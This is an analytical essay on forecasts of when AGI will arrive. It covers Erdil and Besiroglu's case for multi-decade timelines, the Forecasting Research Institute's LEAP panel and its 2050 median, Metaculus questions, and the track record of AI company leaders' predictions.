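Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the best-known recent argument that AGI is a long way off, though they expect AI to do nearly all work eventually. They helped run Epoch AI, which collects data on AI's computing power, cost and progress. In 2025 they left to start Mechanize, which aims in the long term to automate all valuable work in the economy. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that April, they predicted that AI would cause explosive economic growth, but much later than most people working on AI in San Francisco expected.

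### What Erdil and Besiroglu dated

Patel asked when there would be a "drop-in" replacement for a remote worker. Erdil said AI that can do "literally everything" a person can do remotely would arrive around 2045. Besiroglu expected the wait to be five years, or 20%, shorter. Erdil's definition is close to Davidson's definition of AGI, which doesn't require a body either.

The figure of 30 years came mostly from Patel, who asked why automating remote work would take "another 30" and titled that part of the interview "AGI will take another 3 decades." Erdil (2025) put his median at about 20 years in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, with a 30% chance within ten years. A constant chance of about 3.4% a year would give the same two figures, though he reached them another way.

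Erdil did have a date about 30 years away, but it was for when the US economy would grow by more than 5% a year, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. He debated the timing in March 2025 with Matthew Barnett, an Epoch AI colleague who expected faster change and later wrote for Mechanize, in a podcast episode called *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*

| Forecaster | Event | Median year | Horizon |
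|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu | AI can do all remote work | About 2040 | About 15 years |
| Erdil | AI can do all remote work | About 2045 | About 20 years |
| Erdil | US economy grows more than 5% a year | 2055–2060 | 30–35 years |

### Moravec's paradox

Their argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI tends to master things people find hard, like chess and multiplying long numbers, well before things people find easy, like picking up a cup. Michie had noticed this by 1973, and Brooks relies on it too.

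Besiroglu attributed the paradox to evolution. People have played chess for a very short time and have used advanced language for perhaps 100,000 years, so natural selection has done little to improve the brain at either. Seeing and moving are far older, and brains are extremely good at them. It is therefore easier for a machine to match people at chess than at working in a kitchen.

If this is right, people will overrate AI that does impressive things. A person who wins programming contests is usually a good engineer, but Besiroglu pointed out that in early 2025 the model that seemed best at contest problems was not the best at helping people write code. Erdil's example was Anthropic's model Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude could probably have told a player how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game itself.

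Remote work doesn't involve physical tasks such as picking up cups, so the paradox has to be extended to cover it. Erdil thinks that animals already have many of the abilities a good worker needs, including the ability to pursue long-term goals. Patel replied that no animal can book a flight, and that people differ from other animals because they can make a plan and carry it out in unfamiliar surroundings. If that ability evolved recently, the paradox implies that AI should acquire it soon. Erdil answered that people's advantage comes mainly from language and culture, which let them learn from one another far more efficiently than animals can. The paradox can't settle this disagreement, because nobody knows how long ago the abilities used in office work evolved.

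In 2025 the evidence mostly favored Erdil. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that training models to reason made them much better at mathematics and coding but didn't enable them to book a flight or organize an event. One senior employee of an AI company moved his AGI forecast later as a result. Erdil had expected AI to be able to book flights by the end of 2025, though he added that this is a tiny part of anybody's job.

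The evidence on software changed early in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI finishing very large programming jobs when the results are easy to check and few new ideas are needed. It raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. These tasks are still unusually tidy, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even a benchmark that experts carefully assembled from realistic work is a poor guide to when AI can do a whole job.

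The mathematical discoveries of 2026 fit the paradox quite well, because advanced mathematics is recent in evolutionary terms and Besiroglu had listed it among the things AI learns fastest. But they are hard to reconcile with Erdil's view that reasoning models solved problems mainly by knowing a lot. He had also said that he had never seen such a model produce a mathematical concept that was even slightly interesting to a mathematician. Within 18 months, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

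A more general reply is that what AI can't do yet is a weak basis for a forecast decades ahead. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, which assumed that computers could take over a task only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Generative AI made that assumption obsolete within about ten years.

### How much computation would AI workers need?

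Erdil also uses the paradox to argue that AI will lose its advantage in speed and cost as it takes on work that brains do well. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the sort of web research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. By the time AI can do all remote work, he expects it to need at least as much computation as the people who do that work now.

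Like Cotra, he estimates that a human brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to about 8 × 10²⁴ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹, equivalent to four million brains. If chip prices keep falling at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations a second in 20 years, roughly ten times the capacity of all human brains. He treats this as a natural point for AI's work to become more important to the economy than people's.

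The calculation is meant to cover remote workers, but it counts everybody's brains. Suppose one person in ten does remote work for 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Their working brains would then account for only 2.4% of the total, or about 50 times Nvidia's 2024 figure instead of 2,000 times. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI data showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If that continued, capacity would grow 50-fold by early 2028. Having enough chips wouldn't mean anyone knew how to build the AI workers, but this part of the argument supports 2045 much less than it first appears to.

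Erdil has a second reason for doubting that AI workers will be unusually efficient. In early 2025 the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each top-end chip in use, about the same as the world's economic output per person, and revenue per chip hadn't grown since ChatGPT came out. But companies use many of their chips for training and experiments, which earn nothing at the time, so this figure understates what a chip earns when serving customers.

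### One major advance for every thousandfold increase in computation

Besiroglu also counted past advances. In a little over a decade, the computation used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Over that time, AI had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason and write code. That is about one major advance every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in computation. He thought AI might need several more to do remote work, such as staying coherent over long projects, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as well as a person does. But he saw room for only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centers and power plants took up a sizable share of the world's output.

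At the old rate, that is enough for one more advance. If three are missing, they need nine orders of magnitude more computation, at least five of which must come after the spending boom. Cheaper chips alone would take about 40 years to supply those five if computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed. Better algorithms and economic growth would shorten the wait, but Besiroglu didn't estimate by how much, so the count is better evidence for "a long time" than for 2040.

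Patel objected that the latest advances had needed little extra computation. Turning a language model into ChatGPT took about 1% more, and teaching models to reason seemed to take similarly little. Besiroglu answered that these advances look easy only in hindsight. Someone who wanted to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of processors, trillions of words of text and many other improvements that didn't exist yet. He is right about 2015, but today's models may already be a sufficient basis for what is missing. Three past advances are also too few to establish a rate, especially as somebody else might have counted two or six.

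One ability on Besiroglu's list, working for a long time without losing track, has since improved quickly. By March 2026, AI was doing such long software tasks that Cotra gave up forecasts she had made in January. At a doubling every seven months, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. Training runs needn't grow at exactly the same rate, but they can't have grown a thousandfold in that time. So at least in software, this ability took much less growth in compute than Besiroglu's rate would suggest.

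He and his co-founders soon gave a different account of what was missing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, blamed a shortage of training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a grade. The environments of the time were crude. A simulated version of the office messaging program Slack, for example, had no search function or notifications. The founders compared the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text available in digital form in 1980. They have a commercial interest in this diagnosis because their company, Mechanize, sells such environments to AI companies. If they are right, though, the wait for AGI depends partly on how fast people can build environments, which need not take decades.

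### Can AI speed up AI research?

Most forecasts of AGI within a few years assume that AI will first automate AI research and then improve itself rapidly. Erdil gives about a 10% chance that a strong version of this will happen within ten years. In that version, algorithms improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He calls his arguments on this point "not very strong."

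One argument is that research is harder to automate than it looks. Tests of AI on research tasks use small problems with a clear score, whereas researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving. The other argument is that progress depends on experiments as well as thought. Besiroglu noted that AI algorithms began to improve faster when computing power began to grow faster, and that the important ideas mostly come from laboratories with many chips. Several of those ideas, including the transformer, were ways of using chips more effectively. Erdil adds that many improvements work only in large models, so researchers with little computing power might never find them.

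Patel mentioned an informal survey in which AI researchers told Daniel Kokotajlo that with a thirtieth of their computation, they would still make a third of their usual progress. Under the square-root formula Cotra used to estimate the speedup at Anthropic, they would make only 18%, so the researchers thought computation mattered less than her formula implies. Erdil replied that a researcher who lost computation would still benefit from everyone else's discoveries. Nobody knows what would happen if the whole industry had 30 times less computation. Besiroglu said some companies have teams with different mixtures of staff and computation, and wished they would publish the results.

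Critics have also objected that Erdil's estimates give no weight to AI that thinks much faster than people or is much cleverer. Experiments take time however fast a researcher thinks, but a cleverer researcher may need fewer of them.

Events in 2026 have partly tested this premise. METR estimates that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That is well short of the tenfold acceleration Erdil considered unlikely, and Anthropic was also adding chips. But Erdil had written that he expected no substantial acceleration in algorithms until AI had automated much of the economy. Todd reports that people used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and that by October 2026 AI still had no large effect on employment or economic output. If METR is right, the acceleration started far earlier than Erdil expected.

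### From revenue to a date

Erdil considers revenue the most reliable trend to extrapolate, because it measures what AI is worth to the people who use it. He first estimated how much the AI industry would earn if it did all remote work. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so the worldwide figure would be roughly $30 trillion if other countries had the same share of such jobs. He lowered this to $20 trillion because most have a smaller share.

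Erdil then looked at the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. If it kept growing by the same percentage every year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, $80 billion a year, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. He found both projections unrealistic and preferred one in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

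He used the internet as his precedent. The combined revenue of internet companies rose from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, which is about ten doublings. Since then, adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice.

The result depends heavily on the size of the slowdown. Suppose the next doubling takes D years and the growth rate then falls by a fraction s with every doubling, so that each takes k = 1/(1 − s) times as long as the one before. The time needed for N doublings is

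T = D × (kᴺ − 1) / (k − 1),

or simply D × N if there is no slowdown. Going from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes about 7.6 doublings.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Wait if the next doubling takes 12 months | Wait if it takes 7.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 11 years | 7 years |
| 20% | 18 years | 11 years |
| 30% (Erdil's choice) | 33 years | 21 years |
| 50% (a constant amount each year) | 199 years | 124 years |

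Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% wasn't essential, since any estimate that included some slowdown would give a wait of several decades. But in the table, a 10% slowdown adds only a few years, and even a 20% slowdown gives a wait of less than two decades.

The $100 billion starting point roughly matches revenue in July 2026. Todd reports that by then OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that much in annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. In April 2025, Erdil put the whole industry's revenue in the low tens of billions. If that means $25 billion, two companies alone were earning four times as much 15 months later, so revenue had doubled about every seven and a half months.

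Revenue has grown faster than Erdil expected, but his date depends much more on future growth. If revenue kept growing at this rate, it would reach $20 trillion in 2031. If growth slowed to 30% a year from July 2026, revenue would reach that level in 2047, close to his original date. He had said he would be surprised if AI revenue at least doubled every year for eight years, and little more than one of those years has passed.

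The threshold is easier to dispute than the growth rate because it rests on the assumption that AI companies will charge as much as human workers now earn. If competition cut the price to a tenth of that, AI could be doing all remote work when the industry earned $2 trillion. With a 12-month first doubling and Erdil's 30% slowdown, the wait would fall from 33 years to less than nine. Revenue also depends on adoption, so a system capable of all remote work could exist years earlier.

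Forecasts based on revenue don't always give a late date. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* uses revenue in one of its three methods for forecasting when AI will be so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The three methods gave similar answers, and the forecasters' medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. That target is much narrower than automating all remote work. But Erdil and his co-founders argued in May 2025 that nobody can fully automate software engineering without automating nearly everything a person does at a computer, because engineers also plan products and deal with customers. They expected software engineering to be among the first white-collar jobs that AI would start to automate, but among the last that it would automate fully.

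### What they have said since

None of the three seems to have published a new median since 2025. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks people who have given more than one dated forecast, including Erdil and Besiroglu. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu did not. Everyone on the chart who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, and the accompanying text doesn't mention a revision by Erdil or Besiroglu. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* warns that the chart combines different definitions of AGI, sometimes even for the same person, so part of Besiroglu's change between 2023 and 2025 may reflect a change in definition.

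Their careers have changed more than their published AGI dates. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize to improve its coding models. By September Google had completed a deal to hire the company's talent, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026), and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August. The reported price of $1.5 billion works out to over $40 million per employee, which suggests that Google also saw good training environments as scarce. Patel, who had invested in Mechanize and argued with its founders for three hours, has since come to expect superintelligence by 2030.

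Besiroglu said in advance what would change his mind. He gave OpenAI a 40% chance of ever earning $100 billion a year, but said this wouldn't change his mind much because people spend that much on all sorts of things. Earning $500 billion a year would. The two leading companies together would reach $500 billion a year at the end of 2027 if their revenue kept doubling every seven and a half months. His other test was for an AI to download and finish a video game that was released after its training ended and had no guides or discussion online.

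## Forecasting panels: a median of 2050 given in 2026

Erdil's date of about 2045 for AI that can do all remote work was late by San Francisco's standards. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave an even later median date, 2050, for a similar target. LEAP surveys the same AI experts every month and ties their pay to accuracy, so its results may eventually show whose views on AGI deserve the most weight.

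### Who sits on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. To recruit experts whom a government would be likely to consult, the institute invited highly cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers and people who had helped build leading models. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

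Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists, 7% took part, about half the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Other members joined on the recommendation of someone already invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of the original list but 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of the list but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues found that giving more weight to groups that had replied less often hardly changed the results. But people who dismiss the whole subject may still be missing, as in the AI Impacts surveys.

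For questions that come due soon, the institute pays according to scoring rules that reward honesty. The simplest is the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of p is penalized (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. Someone who really thinks the chance is q therefore expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. Exaggerating in either direction costs money on average.

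Scoring a forecast requires a clear way to decide what happened. For example, the institute will settle a question about the share of American work hours that involve AI by using a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study, or a similar study chosen by experts it appoints, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, a copy of the question on a betting site. Forecasters can't be paid in 2026 for the accuracy of a forecast about 2050, so the institute mixes near and distant questions to see whether the people who do best on the near ones have a distinctive view of the distant ones.

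### A median of 2050, or about 2057

LEAP's eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

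Like LEAP's definition, Davidson's leaves out physical work, but it also requires AI to cost no more than a person, so LEAP's is easier to meet in that respect. But the word "every" makes LEAP's definition strict. A system that outdid nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers wouldn't qualify if it were mediocre at therapy. A system that a company kept for its own use wouldn't qualify either. A footnote in the institute's post describes a stricter standard, AI that outperforms the best people, though panelists presumably answered using the main definition.

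The institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that panelists never agree or do so only after 2100. If G(t) is the probability of agreement by year t, assuming it comes before 2100, the overall probability is

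0.8 × G(t).

For the overall probability to reach 50%, G(t) has to be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so interpolating linearly gives an overall median of 2057 or 2058. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 also gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The median is therefore about 31 years away rather than 24.

This is only an estimate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 50%, 20% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 25%, 16% and 90%, and the median of those is 25%. The true figure would therefore have to be calculated by multiplying each panelist's answers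 before taking the median.

The 2050 date is slightly later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave in AI Impacts' 2023 survey for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though HLMI also covers physical work. This difference doesn't show that anyone became more skeptical, because LEAP's experts come from more fields and the two surveys are worded very differently.

### Forecasting what other panelists will say

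The institute asks what panelists will agree on because the forecasts can't be scored until somebody decides whether AGI has arrived. A similar question in the first survey caused a misunderstanding. Panelists were given slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would pick each one, in December 2030, as the closest to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

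Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on an online forum, noticed that a share of panelists isn't a probability, and the blogger titotal worked out the consequences. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also expects 90% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario if progress is rapid, and 20% to pick it even if progress isn't. The share of panelists the expert should expect to pick it is

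0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

An expert who answered 23% and had the same opinion of the panel would think that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the average probably mixes answers to two or three different questions.

The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format by arguing that nobody can score a forecast without an agreed outcome, and that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what everyone else will say. Titotal accepted that such questions have a use, but proposed also asking people directly what they expect, which would add one question and avoid most of the confusion.

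The AGI question in the eighth survey is better, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the answer still depends on both when AGI arrives and when people recognize it. Showing that a system outperforms most professionals in every occupation would take an enormous amount of testing, so a majority might agree only years after the system existed. A panelist who allowed for this delay would have given a later date than the one they expected for AGI itself. LEAP is also due to end in 2028, so there may be no panel to consult in 2050.

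### Superforecasters have moved more than experts

Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP's first such comparison covers AI's effect on society by 2040 rather than AGI, because the AGI question seems to have been new in 2026. Panelists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade," such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century," such as electricity.

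Among the 264 people who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average forecast rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of these participants moved by no more than one level, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

The institute had also asked about AGI in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For about four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They could earn rewards for persuasive reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate. To get a definite outcome, the institute asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The table compares the medians that Hadshar reports with overall probabilities calculated from LEAP's medians.

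| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | – | Over 40% | 80% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | – | About 40% | 80% |

Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2050 roughly doubled while the experts' hardly changed, which closed the large gap between the two groups. The superforecasters' median in 2022 was about 2077, by linear interpolation between their figures for 2050 and 2100. However, the 2022 and 2026 panels were different, and only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the question in 2022.

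Tournament participants also forecast when one system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn an old Atari game. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the tournament's median probability for 2050. That survey, which offered no reward for accuracy, defined AGI as AI that could cheaply and fully substitute for human labor, or that transformed the world as profoundly. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the wording of the question could affect forecasts more than several years of events.

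By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated progress in AI.

### Metaculus and the AI safety leaders

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website open to anyone, expect AGI much earlier. Matthew Barnett, who also debated Erdil, wrote the site's main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test in which the judges try hard to identify it as an AI. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must also have robotic abilities and do well on a broad exam and a set of programming problems.

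| When people forecast | Median | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 | 18 years |
| About early 2025 | 2030 | 5 years |
| October 2025 | 2033 | 8 years |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 years |
| November 2026 | April 2030 | 3½ years |

The latest date comes from about 1,900 forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It is almost the same as the April 2030 median in an older copy of the page, though the median had been three years later in between. A sound forecast can move back and forth like this, but the forecasters had also become less sure. The middle half of the forecast covered about 11 years in the older copy and 17 years in late October 2025.

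Anthony (2020) wrote an easier question, which has a longer forecast history. It is about "weakly general" AI, which has to do things that a typical college graduate finds easy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and about a year later January 2026. The last date was too early, and by October 2025 the median had moved to August 2027. Large revisions toward earlier dates can overshoot even when the direction is right.

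The Metaculus forecast of 2030 and the LEAP forecast of 2050 differ partly because they define AGI differently. A system could pass Barnett's tests and still be worse than a good tax lawyer or magazine editor, so it might be decades away from meeting LEAP's standard. Metaculus requires robotic abilities and LEAP doesn't, but the Metaculus tests are a small sample of what people do at work.

A group of AI safety leaders gave earlier dates than LEAP, and differences in definition can't explain the gap. In February 2026, before the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security, the organizers asked attendees when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 2033. Half of their dates were between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. The organizers' definition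 included manual jobs, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

A likelier explanation is who attended. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away has less reason to make a career of preventing AI disasters, and is less likely to be invited to such a meeting. Attendees had also been reading one another's memos, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 59 independent opinions would be. But they probably follow AI more closely than the average economist. The survey is a good guide to what this community believes, though it can't establish whether those beliefs are correct.

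### How the panel's short forecasts have fared

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts with what had happened. The table includes FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with known answers; LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests AI on competitive programming problems; and METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter measure than the usual 50%.

| Measure | Panel forecasts | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
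|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Most were well below Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, 80% success | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI passed his forecasts on the first two measures a year early. He says he underestimated progress because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also thought in percentage points, when early progress on a benchmark tends to multiply the score. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points for the next six months gives a forecast of 6%, while doubling gives 8%, and the gap grows quickly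 after that.

The panel's forecast about a Millennium Prize problem did no better. In August and September 2025, 277 experts responded to the survey containing this question (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution about a year later. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over about 15 years implies only a 6% chance in the first year. The experts disagreed widely, however, and a quarter of them gave a chance above 81%.

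Forecasters in a separate survey about 2025 did better on benchmarks. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants as mostly junior people with fairly short timelines. The results are some evidence in favor of people who expect AGI soon, but they cover only one year, and extending a benchmark trend by twelve months is much easier than predicting when AGI will arrive.

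Most LEAP panelists correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, so not every forecast was too cautious.

### Is 2050 too late?

In the summer of 2025 the median expert expected AI to take about five years to score 75% on FrontierMath, but it took about one at most. The forecast was too long by at least four years, or roughly a factor of five. The overall AGI median of 2057 can be corrected by either measure, with very different results. Subtracting four years gives 2053, while dividing the 31-year wait by five gives about 2032.

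Subtracting four years makes sense if most of the wait is for abilities that have little to do with mathematics, such as learning on the job or handling work that nobody can easily grade. If the experts misjudged the pace of AI in general, it makes sense to divide by five. The right adjustment is probably somewhere in between. Dividing by five is too much because benchmarks measure tasks with clear answers, which AI learns fastest. But subtracting only four years leaves out any speedup from AI's help with AI research.

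The experts had also seen some of their errors before they gave the 2050 date. By the end of 2025, AI had beaten the forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro and was well ahead of them on FrontierMath. If the experts had already taken those results into account, moving the 2050 date because of them would count them twice. The later results, such as the Millennium problems and METR's finding about the pace of research at Anthropic, are new evidence. So is the fact that the institute's forecasters underestimated AI in both 2022 and 2025. Like the economic forecasters that Nordhaus studied, they seem to revise too slowly, which is a reason to expect an earlier date in LEAP's next survey on the question.

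Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued that AGI was a long way off because researchers had been making optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years and had repeatedly failed to foresee the obstacles. Others thought that larger models wouldn't be enough, and that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough or a better understanding of the human mind. One team's summary nonetheless warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI."

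The argument from history is a good reason to give a wide range of dates, but it is weaker now than in 2022 because recent errors have mostly been in the other direction. The argument about a breakthrough is harder to test and, like the AAAI survey's result on scaling, doesn't by itself imply a late date.

Tournament teams also cited Cotra's revision, the AI Impacts survey and Metaculus as evidence for earlier dates, so any agreement among these forecasts is partly due to forecasters reading one another's work.

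A newer argument for a long wait is financial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some LEAP forecasters attribute high company valuations and the rush to build data centers to a bubble. If investors pulled out, computing power would grow more slowly, and AI would probably advance more slowly too.

An expectation of this kind might explain why the median expert's forecasts in the eighth survey imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. The METR time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. That is only about one and a quarter more doublings, so progress would have to become at least four times slower. The superforecasters'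 date for eight hours was 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

The experts may have expected such a sudden change, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. A model had reached a time horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, they will reach eight hours in early 2027, about three years before the experts' date.

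## Company leaders and the authors of AI 2027: the short forecasts

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly expect AGI by the early 2030s, while the median LEAP expert gave 2050. The dates in several of the leaders' forecasts have already passed. *AI 2027* also forecasts AGI soon, and its published updates give the reasons for each move to a later or earlier date.

### What company leaders predicted

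Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has the longest forecasting record. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports that, before DeepMind existed, he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He also predicted that computers doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer was officially measured at that speed until 2022.

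At the end of 2011, Legg left his date unchanged and added an intermediate step. He expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play games, chat and control a robot arm, came closest to this description when it appeared in 2022, though it couldn't process sound. Both intermediate steps were therefore at least two years late, but the final date didn't change.

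Legg still gives a 50% chance by 2028, now for "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories, three to six years later, or 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. "Human-level AI" could have meant either one in 2009, so it is unclear whether Legg has kept his forecast or made it easier to meet.

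The table compares his forecast with those of other leaders. Elon Musk runs the AI company xAI, Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Ben Goertzel, who founded the AI company SingularityNET, gave his dates at a 2024 conference, as Al-Sibai reports in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
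| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | About 2028 | Open |
| Musk | 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Goertzel | 2024 | Human-level AGI, most likely in 2029 or 2030 | 2027–2032 | Open |
| Altman | 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | 2030 or later | Open |
| Altman | 2025 | First AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Disputed |
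| Amodei | 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI", at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Early 2027 | Open |
| Hassabis | 2025 | AGI in 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions about AI, had settled five of its eleven entries by September 2026 and counted only one as correct. That was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists and forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei. This record is weak evidence about forecasts for 2030, because the site picks the predictions that attract the most attention and all five settled ones were due by 2025.

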